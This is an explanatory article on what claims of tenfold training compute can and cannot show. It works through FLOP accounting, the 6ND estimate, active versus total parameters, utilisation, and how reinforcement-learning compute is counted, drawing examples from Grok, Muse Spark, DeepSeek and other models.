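# Claims of "ten times the compute": what comparisons of AI training runs can and cannot show

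## What a claim of "ten times the compute" leaves unsaid

AI developers often describe a new model by the amount of computation, or "compute", used to train it, usually as a multiple of an earlier model's. In January 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok chatbots, wrote on X that Grok 3 was coming soon: "Pretraining is now complete with 10X more compute than Grok 2." Shilov, in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, linked the statement to Colossus, xAI's cluster of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and noted that xAI had disclosed little about the hardware behind Grok 2.

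Other developers have since published tenfold figures of their own: Meta in April 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor in May and the AI company Magic in September. The three figures measure different things, and understanding how they differ requires knowing what developers spend compute on.

### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. To set the parameters, a training program gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next example. A training run is this process from start to finish. For the largest models, it can use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

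Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. One multiplication or addition of two numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, the usual unit of training compute. Training a recent large model takes 10^25 FLOP or more. FLOP/s is a rate. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. The difference is like that between litres and litres per minute, but everyday phrases blur it. The Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk claims new Grok-3 model outperforms OpenAI and Google rivals* credited Grok 3 with "more than 10 times" the compute power of its predecessor. If power means a rate, it describes a cluster of chips, since a finished model has only the amount of compute that went into it.

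The first and usually longest phase of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large body of data. For text, this means repeatedly guessing the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta's announcement of its current model family, describes pretraining as the phase in which the model acquires its core understanding, reasoning and coding abilities.

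Everything after that is post-training. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. It also includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training program updates the parameters to make the better ones more likely. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a task in which an AI agent removes a feature from working software, the model in training has to write the feature again, and the software's existing tests determine whether the attempt earns a reward. Each attempt uses compute even if the model learns little from it.

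The phases can finish months apart, so a developer may announce one while another is still under way. In November 2026, Musk said that Grok 4.8 had completed pretraining and was undergoing RL, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Any total of the model's compute on that day would have left out the RL still to be done.

### A ratio with four unstated terms

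"Ten times the compute" is a fraction:

multiple = compute of the new model ÷ compute of the baseline

The baseline is the earlier run or rival model that a claim compares with the new one. Announcements rarely specify all four things needed to calculate the ratio: which phases of training count, what unit compute is measured in, where each run begins and ends, and which model is the baseline.

Musk's post named a phase of training, but a month later the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Grok 3 is now available, beats ChatGPT in some benchmarks* (2025) said only that the model "took 10x more compute to train versus Grok 2". A few years ago, omitting the phase would have been harmless. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that most language models until recently took about 100 times as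 much compute in pretraining as in post-training. If two models both have that split, including post-training doesn't change the ratio between their compute totals. Around September 2024, however, developers found ways to get useful improvements from much larger amounts of post-training, which produced the so-called reasoning models.

Grok 3 came out after that change. xAI's launch post, *Grok 3 Beta* (February 2025), described RL "at an unprecedented scale" for the reasoning versions and said the models were still in training. The January figure therefore does not show how much compute Grok 3 took in total, and in February there was no final total. Other claims cover only RL. Cursor, for example, wrote that its model Composer 1.5 "scaled reinforcement learning by over 20x". If the earlier model used very little RL, a 20-fold increase may add only modestly to total training compute.

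A developer also chooses which unit to count, such as operations, chip-hours (one chip occupied for one hour, whatever it computes in that time), chips or money. These would all give the same multiple if every chip worked at the same speed, cost the same and ran for the same time. But developers tend to train successive models on successive generations of hardware, so the multiples can differ. Counting operations also requires a convention, because chips can multiply numbers at higher or lower precision. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends treating all operations alike whatever their precision.

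There is more disagreement about where a run begins and ends. Developers try out designs, abandon runs that go wrong and sometimes use one model to produce training data for another. The Frontier Model Forum would exclude discarded versions and branches, reasoning that the final model does not explicitly include information from them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for counting all the compute a developer uses on the way to the final system, including the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs the system learned from, because narrower rules encourage developers to shift work into whatever is not counted. There is no agreed standard for choosing between these counts. A related difficulty arises when a developer builds on another company's model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot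 had already trained and released, so the compute figure for Composer 2.5 depends heavily on whether Moonshot's share is included.

The baseline for the Grok 3 claim changed within weeks. Musk had compared the model with Grok 2, but xAI's launch post said that the company had trained it "with 10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models", without specifying which models or which phase of training. If Grok 2 and the best models from other companies used different amounts of training compute, the two statements cannot both be exactly right for the same phase. Cursor's announcement says that Cursor and SpaceXAI, the AI business formed when SpaceX acquired xAI, are training a much larger model "using 10x more total compute". The word "total" suggests that the figure covers more than one phase, but the sentence gives no baseline.

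A hypothetical example shows how much these choices can change the answer. Suppose a developer pretrains an older model with 10^25 FLOP, using 10,000 chips for 1,000 hours. Each chip does 10^18 useful operations an hour and costs $2 an hour. The developer later pretrains a newer model with 10^26 FLOP, using 25,000 chips for 2,000 hours. These chips do twice as many useful operations an hour and cost $3 an hour. Post-training adds 10^24 FLOP to the older model and 3.2 × 10^25 to the newer one. Including experiments and abandoned runs, the developer uses a total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP on the older model and 4 × 10^26 on the newer one.

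| What the claim counts | Older model | Newer model | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips used in pretraining | 10,000 | 25,000 | 2.5 |
| Pretraining chip-hours | 10 million | 50 million | 5 |
| Cost of pretraining | $20 million | $150 million | 7.5 |
| Pretraining operations | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10 |
| Pretraining and post-training operations | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.32 × 10^26 FLOP | 12 |
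| All operations, with experiments and abandoned runs | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 20 |
| Post-training operations | 10^24 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 32 |

Every multiple in the table is true, and the largest is almost 13 times the smallest. Changing the baseline gives still other multiples. If the best earlier model was a rival's, pretrained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the newer model used ten times the pretraining compute of its own predecessor but only twice that of the rival's model.

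There is also no standard way to convert one row into another. Here the number of chips understates the growth in operations, because the newer chips are faster and run for longer. If a developer instead moved to a much larger cluster and finished in half the time, the chip count would overstate the growth.

### Compute used, available and needed

Even when all four terms are settled, a reader still needs to know what kind of statement the multiple appears in. Musk's post was about compute used, meaning the operations xAI had already performed in training Grok 3.

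A statement about a cluster describes the compute available. In September 2024, Musk announced in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced that Colossus was online with 100,000 H100 chips and would double in size within months. The size of a cluster limits how much arithmetic its owner can do in a day, but the compute used to train a given model also depends on how many days the training runs and what share of the chips it uses. The same cluster may also be running experiments or serving customers.

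Reports of the Grok 3 launch show how easily the compute used to train a model can be confused with the speed of the machine. According to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025), xAI researchers said they had trained the model with 10 to 15 times more compute than Grok 2. R&D World gave nearly the same numbers for the machine. Colossus was said to be ten times more powerful than xAI's previous supercomputer, and Musk thought the real value might be closer to 15. Compute used is speed multiplied by time, so both reports can be right if xAI trained the two models for about the same time and kept each machine about equally busy. Outsiders can check this only roughly, from chip counts and dates. Cursor likewise follows its "10x more total compute" with a mention of Colossus 2's "million H100-equivalents", meaning chips that together match the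 rated speed of a million H100s. That figure describes the hardware available to the partners, not the size of the run.

The third statement, that the same result needed less compute, is the easiest to misread because the multiple describes a reduction rather than an increase. In its announcement of Muse Spark, Meta says that its new pretraining methods can reach the same capabilities "with over an order of magnitude less compute" than Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model. Meta trained a series of small models with the new methods, fitted a scaling law to them (a curve that relates compute to performance), and compared how much compute each approach would need to reach a given level of performance. The claim is therefore about a training method. Meta's post doesn't give the total compute used to train Muse Spark, which may have been less than Maverick's, the same, or more.

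Fortune (2026) stayed close to Meta's wording. VentureBeat applied the claim to the finished model, reporting that Muse Spark had reached its level of reasoning with less than a tenth of Maverick's compute, and credited the saving to "thought compression". Meta's post uses that term for an effect of RL, in which Meta penalised the model for thinking too long and it learned to solve problems with fewer tokens. This means the model needs less compute to produce answers, but it does not explain a saving in pretraining.

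A developer can use more compute from one model to the next even as it needs less to reach a given level of performance. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched an openly available model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with about 50 times fewer operations, then trained a better model with ten times more compute. A headline could accurately use either number, but the first would suggest that Magic's compute use was falling and the second that it was rising.

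### Who relies on these multiples

Rivals and investors are the most immediate audience for such a claim. The Irish Examiner's report on Grok 3 mentioned the tenfold claim alongside xAI's competition with OpenAI and its talks to raise about $10 billion, and cautioned that nobody had independently verified xAI's claims about performance. Competitors can infer from a large multiple that a company can build and run big clusters. Many readers also infer that the model is better, but that requires separate evidence.

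Forecasters use trends in training compute to guess at the capability of future models, reasoning that capability has risen with compute in the past. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI historically used around 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT, and that GPT-5 broke the pattern. People also reason this way from single claims. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, took the new models as a sign that spending more computation on training was still a viable path to more capable AI. That is a reasonable reading, but Grok 3 also had large-scale RL, and its scores do not show how much of the gain came from the larger pretraining run that Musk announced.

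Regulators have used amounts of training compute as legal thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes two of them. The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and a US export framework, since rescinded, used 10^26. The paper estimates that such thresholds will capture 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028. The two thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so an ambiguity as large as the one in the invented example is enough to move a model's compute figure from one threshold to the other.

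Rules of this kind generally add pretraining and post-training compute together. Epoch AI argues that this total is becoming a weaker guide to capability as developers rely more on synthetic data and on models that learn from other models, work that the rules often miss. Casper and colleagues want developers to file itemised accounts that list each activity, the compute it used and the reasons for any omissions. Musk's post gave only one number, one phase of training and the name of an older model. With an itemised account for both models, anyone could calculate whichever multiple they needed.

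## How pretraining compute is counted

Pretraining is the easiest phase of training to count, because the model does almost the same arithmetic for every token of its training data. The usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes. If the developer goes through the same data twice, each token counts twice.

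### Where the six comes from

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived the rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a study of how language models improve with size, data and compute. Nearly all of a model's parameters are weights, the numbers by which the model multiplies its inputs. For each token, the model multiplies an input by each weight and adds the result to a running total. With two operations per weight, the forward pass, from input to prediction, takes about 2N FLOP per token.

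Many chips perform the multiplication and the addition as a single step. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database of AI models, still counts that step as two FLOP, to match how chipmakers usually state speeds. A developer that counted it as one would report half the compute for the same run.

The training program then performs a backward pass, which works back from the prediction error through the model's layers. At each layer, the program calculates how the error depends on the weights, so that it can adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the previous layer. Each of these two calculations takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the backward pass takes four FLOP per weight for each token. The forward and backward passes together take 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

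### What the rule leaves out

The largest omission is usually attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the ones before it. The cost of these comparisons depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that, in a standard design, attention adds a fraction of roughly

context length ÷ (12 × width)

to the 2N of the forward pass, where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. They trained mostly on stretches of 1,024 tokens. For a model with a width of 1,600, the addition is about 5%, and they dropped it.

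Attention takes up a larger share of the compute when texts are longer, so leaving it out causes a larger error. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses a fuller formula that includes attention for a model of about 8 billion parameters that reads 8,192 tokens at a time. The total is 57.9 billion FLOP per token, of which attention accounts for 12.9 billion, or 22%. At extreme lengths, a model with more parameters can even need less compute per token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger of the two V4 models has more active parameters than DeepSeek-V3.2 but needs only 27% as many operations to produce a token when the context is a million tokens long, because DeepSeek redesigned attention.

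Developers often limit this compute by pretraining on shorter texts, then training on longer ones in a brief later stage. For DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 119,000 chip-hours for the later stage and 2.664 million for pretraining.

The rule also leaves out repeated work. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so the training program can discard most of them and recalculate them when needed. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes this as running the forward pass a second time. Doing so for the whole model raises the work by a third, from 6N to 8N per token, without changing the finished model.

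Finally, some parameters are used in little or no multiplication, mainly those in the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. For each token, the model just looks up one row of the table. The table grows in proportion to the model's width, while the other parameters grow roughly with the square of the width, so the table is a larger share of the parameters in small models. In the 8-billion-parameter model above, embeddings make up 525 million of the parameters. Researchers differ on whether to include them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left them out of N, while the later study behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model included them.

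These omissions affect the ratio between two runs less than they affect either run's total. If attention adds 12% to both runs, the ratio doesn't change. It does change if the omitted compute is a larger share of one run than of the other, for example because one model trained on much longer texts.

### Active and total parameters

A much larger error can come from using the wrong N. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many of its parameters in separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token in either pass, so N in the rule has to be the number of active parameters, which are the ones that process a given token.

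DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The count is

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times the correct figure. That error would put the model at six times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, when the correct figure is a third of the threshold. Total parameter count is a poor guide even to which of two models took more compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, a dense model with 405 billion parameters. That is more than 11 times the compute for DeepSeek-V3, although the Llama model has 40% fewer parameters in total.

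The same calculation works for any model whose developer publishes N and D. DeepSeek did so for both V4 models, and so did the American company Reflection for its first open-weight model, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6ND | Multiple of DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1 |
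| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.0 |
| Beam | 501 billion | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.0 |

DeepSeek's pretraining compute therefore roughly tripled from V3 to V4-Pro, as the number of active parameters grew by a factor of 1.3 and the number of tokens by 2.2. Using total parameters for both models would give a higher multiple, 5.3, because V4-Pro activates a smaller share of its parameters than V3 does. The 6ND estimate for V4-Pro is also too close to 10^25 FLOP to establish whether the actual compute was above or below that figure. If the estimate omits just over 3%, the actual compute was above it.

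The number of active parameters is hard to estimate from outside. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated that 50 billion were active. *K2-Horizon* (2026) later listed 104 billion, so a compute estimate based on the first figure would have been about half the correct value. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and the 50 billion may have come from multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896. That calculation overlooks the attention layers and other parts that process every token. Even a developer's own report can be unclear. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives that model's active parameters as "8B/16B", and the choice between the two figures can change the compute estimate by a factor of two.

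D is easier to establish, though the amount of text in a token varies. Each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and some cut it into larger pieces than others. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion training tokens and estimates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers it compared. The compute count should use 12.5 trillion, since the model processed that many tokens. But the ratio of two models' token counts may differ from the ratio of the amounts of text they were trained on.

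### Estimating from the hardware

Developers of closed models rarely publish N and D. For these models, the alternative is to start from the chips:

C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The peak is the chip's rated speed. Utilisation is the useful operations the chip performs as a share of that peak. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large distributed training runs at 30–50%, and prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires an assumption about utilisation. (RL raises further problems, since the model also has to generate its own attempts.)

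DeepSeek-V3 is one of the few large models for which DeepSeek or anyone else has published enough to try both methods. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, measured the speed of training this model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips while comparing two designs for the network between them. Each chip performed 385 trillion useful FLOP/s, or 38.94% of its peak, which implies a peak of about 989 trillion. (This is the peak for 16-bit numbers, although DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit.) With the 2.664 million chip-hours that DeepSeek recorded for pretraining, the estimate is

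2.664 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3894 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The total of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP is 12% more than 6ND gives, and attention explains most of the gap. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes about 250 billion FLOP per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, while 6N is 222 billion. Multiplying 250 billion by 14.8 trillion tokens gives the same total.

The two methods are not independent, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. To calculate utilisation, engineers normally work out the operations per token from the model's design and multiply by the tokens processed each second, so the 38.94% already includes a count of operations. The comparison does test whether the full run kept up the speed of the network experiment, and it seems to have done so. At the 272.8 billion tokens a day that Zhao and colleagues measured, 14.8 trillion tokens would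 take 54 days on 2,048 chips, or about 2.67 million chip-hours.

Zhao and colleagues also give a second utilisation for the same test, 43.73%, which counts every possible comparison between tokens. The lower figure excludes the almost half that are unnecessary because each token in a model of this kind attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Using the higher figure would raise the estimate to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, 26% above 6ND, even though the chips did the same work. Someone who knew only the chip-hours and assumed a utilisation of 30–50% would get an estimate between 2.8 and 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

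Uncertainty about utilisation also makes multiples uncertain. If chip-hours multiplied by peak speed rose tenfold between two runs, and each run's utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the number of operations could have risen by a factor of anywhere from 6 to 17.

Recomputation raises a similar problem. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) distinguishes model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which counts only the operations required for one forward and one backward pass, from hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU), which counts every operation the chips perform, including recomputation. If a training program repeats the whole forward pass, an MFU of 36% corresponds to an HFU of about 48%. Only compute calculated from MFU is comparable with 6ND. A developer that used HFU for its new model and MFU for the old one could report a 7.5-fold increase in compute as tenfold.

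Reported chip-hours can include time when the chips were not training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) itemises the chip-hours used for a model for Indian languages, and for one stage it lists 4,977 hours of allocated cluster time, including startup and recovery. Multiplying those hours by a utilisation measured while training ran smoothly would overstate the number of operations.

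### Different ways to reach ten times

Since C is a product, a developer can increase it tenfold by raising N, D or both. The table starts from an invented model with 20 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. The last column is 2N because a finished model needs only the forward pass to produce a token.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute | FLOP per token produced |
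|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 40 billion |
| Ten times the parameters | 200 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 400 billion |
| Ten times the data | 20 billion | 100 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40 billion |
| About 3.2 times each | 63 billion | 32 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 126 billion |

All three successors could be described as having "ten times the pretraining compute", but one of them takes ten times as much compute to run as another.

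Real models also differ in compute because of their size or the amount of data they were trained on. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, both trained on 300 billion tokens. The larger version took almost 14 times the compute because of its size alone. *UberWeb* (2026) includes two models with 3 billion parameters, one trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 11 trillion, so data alone accounts for an 11-fold difference in compute.

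Researchers have disagreed about how best to divide an increase in compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of it should go into a larger model. Under their formula, ten times the compute means about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. Researchers at DeepMind later concluded from experiments that both should grow by the same factor. They tested this with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens. Its predecessor, Gopher, has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens. The two models took almost the same compute to train (5.6 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher), and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

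A developer may prefer a smaller model trained on more data to the best model for a given amount of training compute, because the smaller one is cheaper to run. DeepSeek offers both kinds. V4-Pro took almost four times the training compute of V4-Flash, and nearly all of the difference comes from its larger size, as the two trained on similar amounts of data. DeepSeek reports that Flash does worse on tests of knowledge, which the company attributes to its having fewer parameters, but comes close to Pro on reasoning when given more time.

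Developers can also add experts without changing how many process each token. This gives the model more room to store what it learns but barely changes its pretraining compute as estimated by 6ND. Beam and DeepSeek-V3 took about the same compute, for example, but V3 has 170 billion more parameters in total.

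## How reinforcement learning compute is counted

In RL, unlike in pretraining, the model writes the text it learns from. The chips generate attempts, score them and train on some or all of them, and each step takes a different number of operations per token. The chips also work far less efficiently on some steps than on others, so an RL run can look large in chip-hours but small in FLOP.

### One step of reinforcement learning

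DeepSeek has published more about the RL behind its reasoning model R1 than most developers have about theirs. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3 was trained on reasoning problems with known answers. Each attempt at a problem is called a rollout, and the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several rollouts for the same question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's longer report, gives the settings for a related model with 32 billion parameters. That model wrote 8,192 rollouts at a time, 16 for each question, and the training program then processed them in 16 batches, updating the parameters after each one.

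The model begins the step by generating an answer, with one forward pass per token. Each pass takes about 2N FLOP, where N is again the number of active parameters. The answer is then scored. For a maths problem, a short program can compare it with the correct answer, which takes almost no compute.

The training program then calculates the probability the model assigned to each token in the rollouts, which it needs in order to make tokens in better rollouts more likely and those in worse rollouts less likely. Many developers also keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, and penalise the model in training if its probabilities drift too far from the copy's. The reference model has to process every rollout, which adds a forward pass of 2N per token. Finally, the program runs the model forwards and backwards over the rollouts again and updates the parameters, which takes 6N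 per token, as in pretraining.

The total is therefore 8N per token without a reference model and 10N with one. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses 10N, but notes that the figure rises to 12N if the program needs a separate forward pass to compute the probabilities from before the update. The extra pass can be necessary when the program updates the parameters several times on one set of rollouts, as DeepSeek did.

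*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) works through the sum for a small run without a reference model. In each of 50 steps, a model with 7 billion parameters attempted 128 questions eight times each, writing an average of 4,200 tokens per attempt. That is about 215 million tokens in all, so the run took

8 × (7 × 10^9) × (2.15 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

The calculation requires the number of tokens, but developers more often publish the number of steps, which is a poor substitute. Guo and colleagues found that their model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during RL, so a late step could take many times the compute of an early one.

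### What belongs in the count

Developers often discard some of the rollouts. Under GRPO, if every attempt at a question earns the same score, none is better than the others and the model has nothing to learn from the comparison. Suppose the training program keeps one rollout in four, and that all are about the same length. For each token it trains on, the model has written four, so the cost per trained token is

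4 × 2N + 6N = 14N

Counting only the rollouts the run kept would give 8N, which is 43% too low. The table applies the different conventions to the small run above. Every row assumes 215 million trained tokens, and the last row also assumes that the model generated four times that many.

| What the count includes | FLOP per trained token | Total for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Update only | 6N | 0.9 × 10^19 |
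| Generation and update | 8N | 1.2 × 10^19 |
| The same, with a reference model | 10N | 1.5 × 10^19 |
| The same, with a separate pass for the earlier probabilities | 12N | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| Generation and update, with three rollouts in four discarded | 14N | 2.1 × 10^19 |

Researchers use different counting methods. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts 6N per token, with no separate term for generation. If a developer did two identical runs, each discarding three of every four rollouts, and counted 6N per token for the first and 14N for the second, it would report a 2.3-fold increase in RL compute.

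The convention also affects how large RL compute appears relative to pretraining compute. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small chess-playing models to find the best split of compute between the two. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. They counted 10N per rollout token. If they had counted only the update, RL's share in the 32% run would have been about 22%.

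The case for counting discarded rollouts seems stronger than the case for leaving them out, because the program had to generate all the rollouts to find the useful ones. The argument for leaving them out is that the model never trained on them, which is also the Frontier Model Forum's reason for excluding abandoned versions of a model. Leaving them out would also omit a large amount of compute. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), which tests a way of saving compute by stopping some rollouts early, generation accounted for 89% of the operations in the unmodified run. At 2N operations per token for generation and 6N for training, the model must have processed about 24 tokens during generation for each one it trained on.

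That figure includes text the model read as well as text it wrote. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* leaves the prompts out of its count. The omission matters little for a short maths question, but an AI agent working on software may read far more than it writes. *sGPO* (2026) also counts generation during a profiling pass, at 2N per token. In this pass, the model attempts every question eight times, and the results are used to make training more efficient.

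A similar question applies to models that grade the rollouts. When a task has no single correct answer, such as translating a sentence, developers often have another model judge the result. *DeepTrans* (2025) used 16 chips to train a translation model with RL, eight of them only to run DeepSeek-V3 as the grader. A formula based on the translation model's parameters and tokens would miss all the work of those eight chips. Developers may not know how much compute grading takes. For *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, the researchers called a judge model over the internet, sometimes twice for one rollout, and had no record of how much compute those calls used.

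Some RL methods also train a value model, which predicts how well a rollout will turn out. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) lists the value model's forward and backward passes separately from the main model's. A value model as large as the main one would add at least another 6N operations per token. GRPO doesn't use a value model, so a developer that switched to it could train on more rollouts with the same number of operations.

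Reinforcement learning also uses ordinary processors to run code, check proofs or simulate a website for an agent. This work is not counted in any multiple of N, and usually not in chip-hours either, since those cover only AI chips. In some runs the work is trivial. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a report on two models for Cantonese, says that calculating rewards over 150 steps took 0.003 hours, or about 11 seconds. In other runs, the AI chips sit idle until the work finishes. *ANCORA* (2026) describes a system that generates problems and tries to solve them while a separate program checks the solutions. Late in training, long rollouts and waiting for the checker took up most of the time, so the reported total of about 200 chip-hours for the final RL stage includes many hours in which the model was not learning.

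### Why generating text uses chips poorly

Even without such delays, chips generate text inefficiently. In pretraining, the whole text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. When generating text, the model must choose each token before it can start on the next. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* explains that a model reads a prompt of any length in one forward pass but needs a separate pass for each token of its response. A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore takes 10,000 passes in sequence.

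Each pass has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and chips do arithmetic much faster than they fetch data. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in two operations per token, so generating a token for one rollout involves only one operation per byte read. To keep the chip busy, the program has to extend about 300 rollouts at once.

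Developers generate many rollouts together, but memory limits how many. For each rollout, the chip has to store intermediate results for all the tokens so far and read them again to produce the next one, so longer rollouts take up more memory. Rollouts also finish at different times. The larger Cantonese model, with 30 billion parameters, averaged about 3,700 tokens per rollout, but a few rollouts reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, and waiting for them took most of the generation time.

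*CantoneseLLM v2* gives timings that show how large the effect can be. In the main RL stage, generation took 373 of the 462 seconds in a typical step for the smaller model, and 770 of 889 seconds for the larger. Under the 8N convention, generation is only a quarter of the operations. If training used every generated token, the chips performed operations about 13 times faster in the rest of the step than during generation for the smaller model, and about 19 times faster for the larger. These ratios vary a lot between runs. In an earlier RL stage that used much less compute, generation took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger.

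### From chip-hours to operations

For most large models, an outsider who wants to know how many operations went into RL has to start from chip-hours and assume a utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, assume 0.15–0.35 for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and 0.05–0.20 for RL. Their range for pretraining is lower than Epoch AI's usual 30–50% because they were studying Chinese companies and assumed that these used H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but, they note, slower memory and connections. (DeepSeek achieved 39% on H800s, so the range may be somewhat pessimistic for a skilled developer.)

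Suppose a developer spends the same number of chip-hours on pretraining and RL, using the same chips. The peak speed and the hours cancel out, leaving

RL operations ÷ pretraining operations = RL utilisation ÷ pretraining utilisation

| Assumption | RL utilisation | Pretraining utilisation | Ratio of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL low, pretraining high | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1/7 |
| Both at their midpoints | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1/2 |
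| RL high, pretraining low | 0.20 | 0.15 | 4/3 |

If RL and pretraining use equal chip-hours, RL probably involves about half as many operations, but the assumptions allow anything from a seventh to four thirds as many. The top of the range is unlikely because the developer would have to run RL unusually efficiently and pretraining unusually inefficiently.

Even this wide range may be too narrow. The appendix to Denain and Wu's analysis gives RL utilisation as 0.01–0.10, which conflicts with the 0.05–0.20 in the main text. Using the appendix's range, the ratio of RL to pretraining utilisation is about 0.22 at the midpoints and 1/35 at the lower extreme. Both ranges for RL are assumptions rather than measurements, and their disagreement reflects how little developers have published about utilisation in RL.

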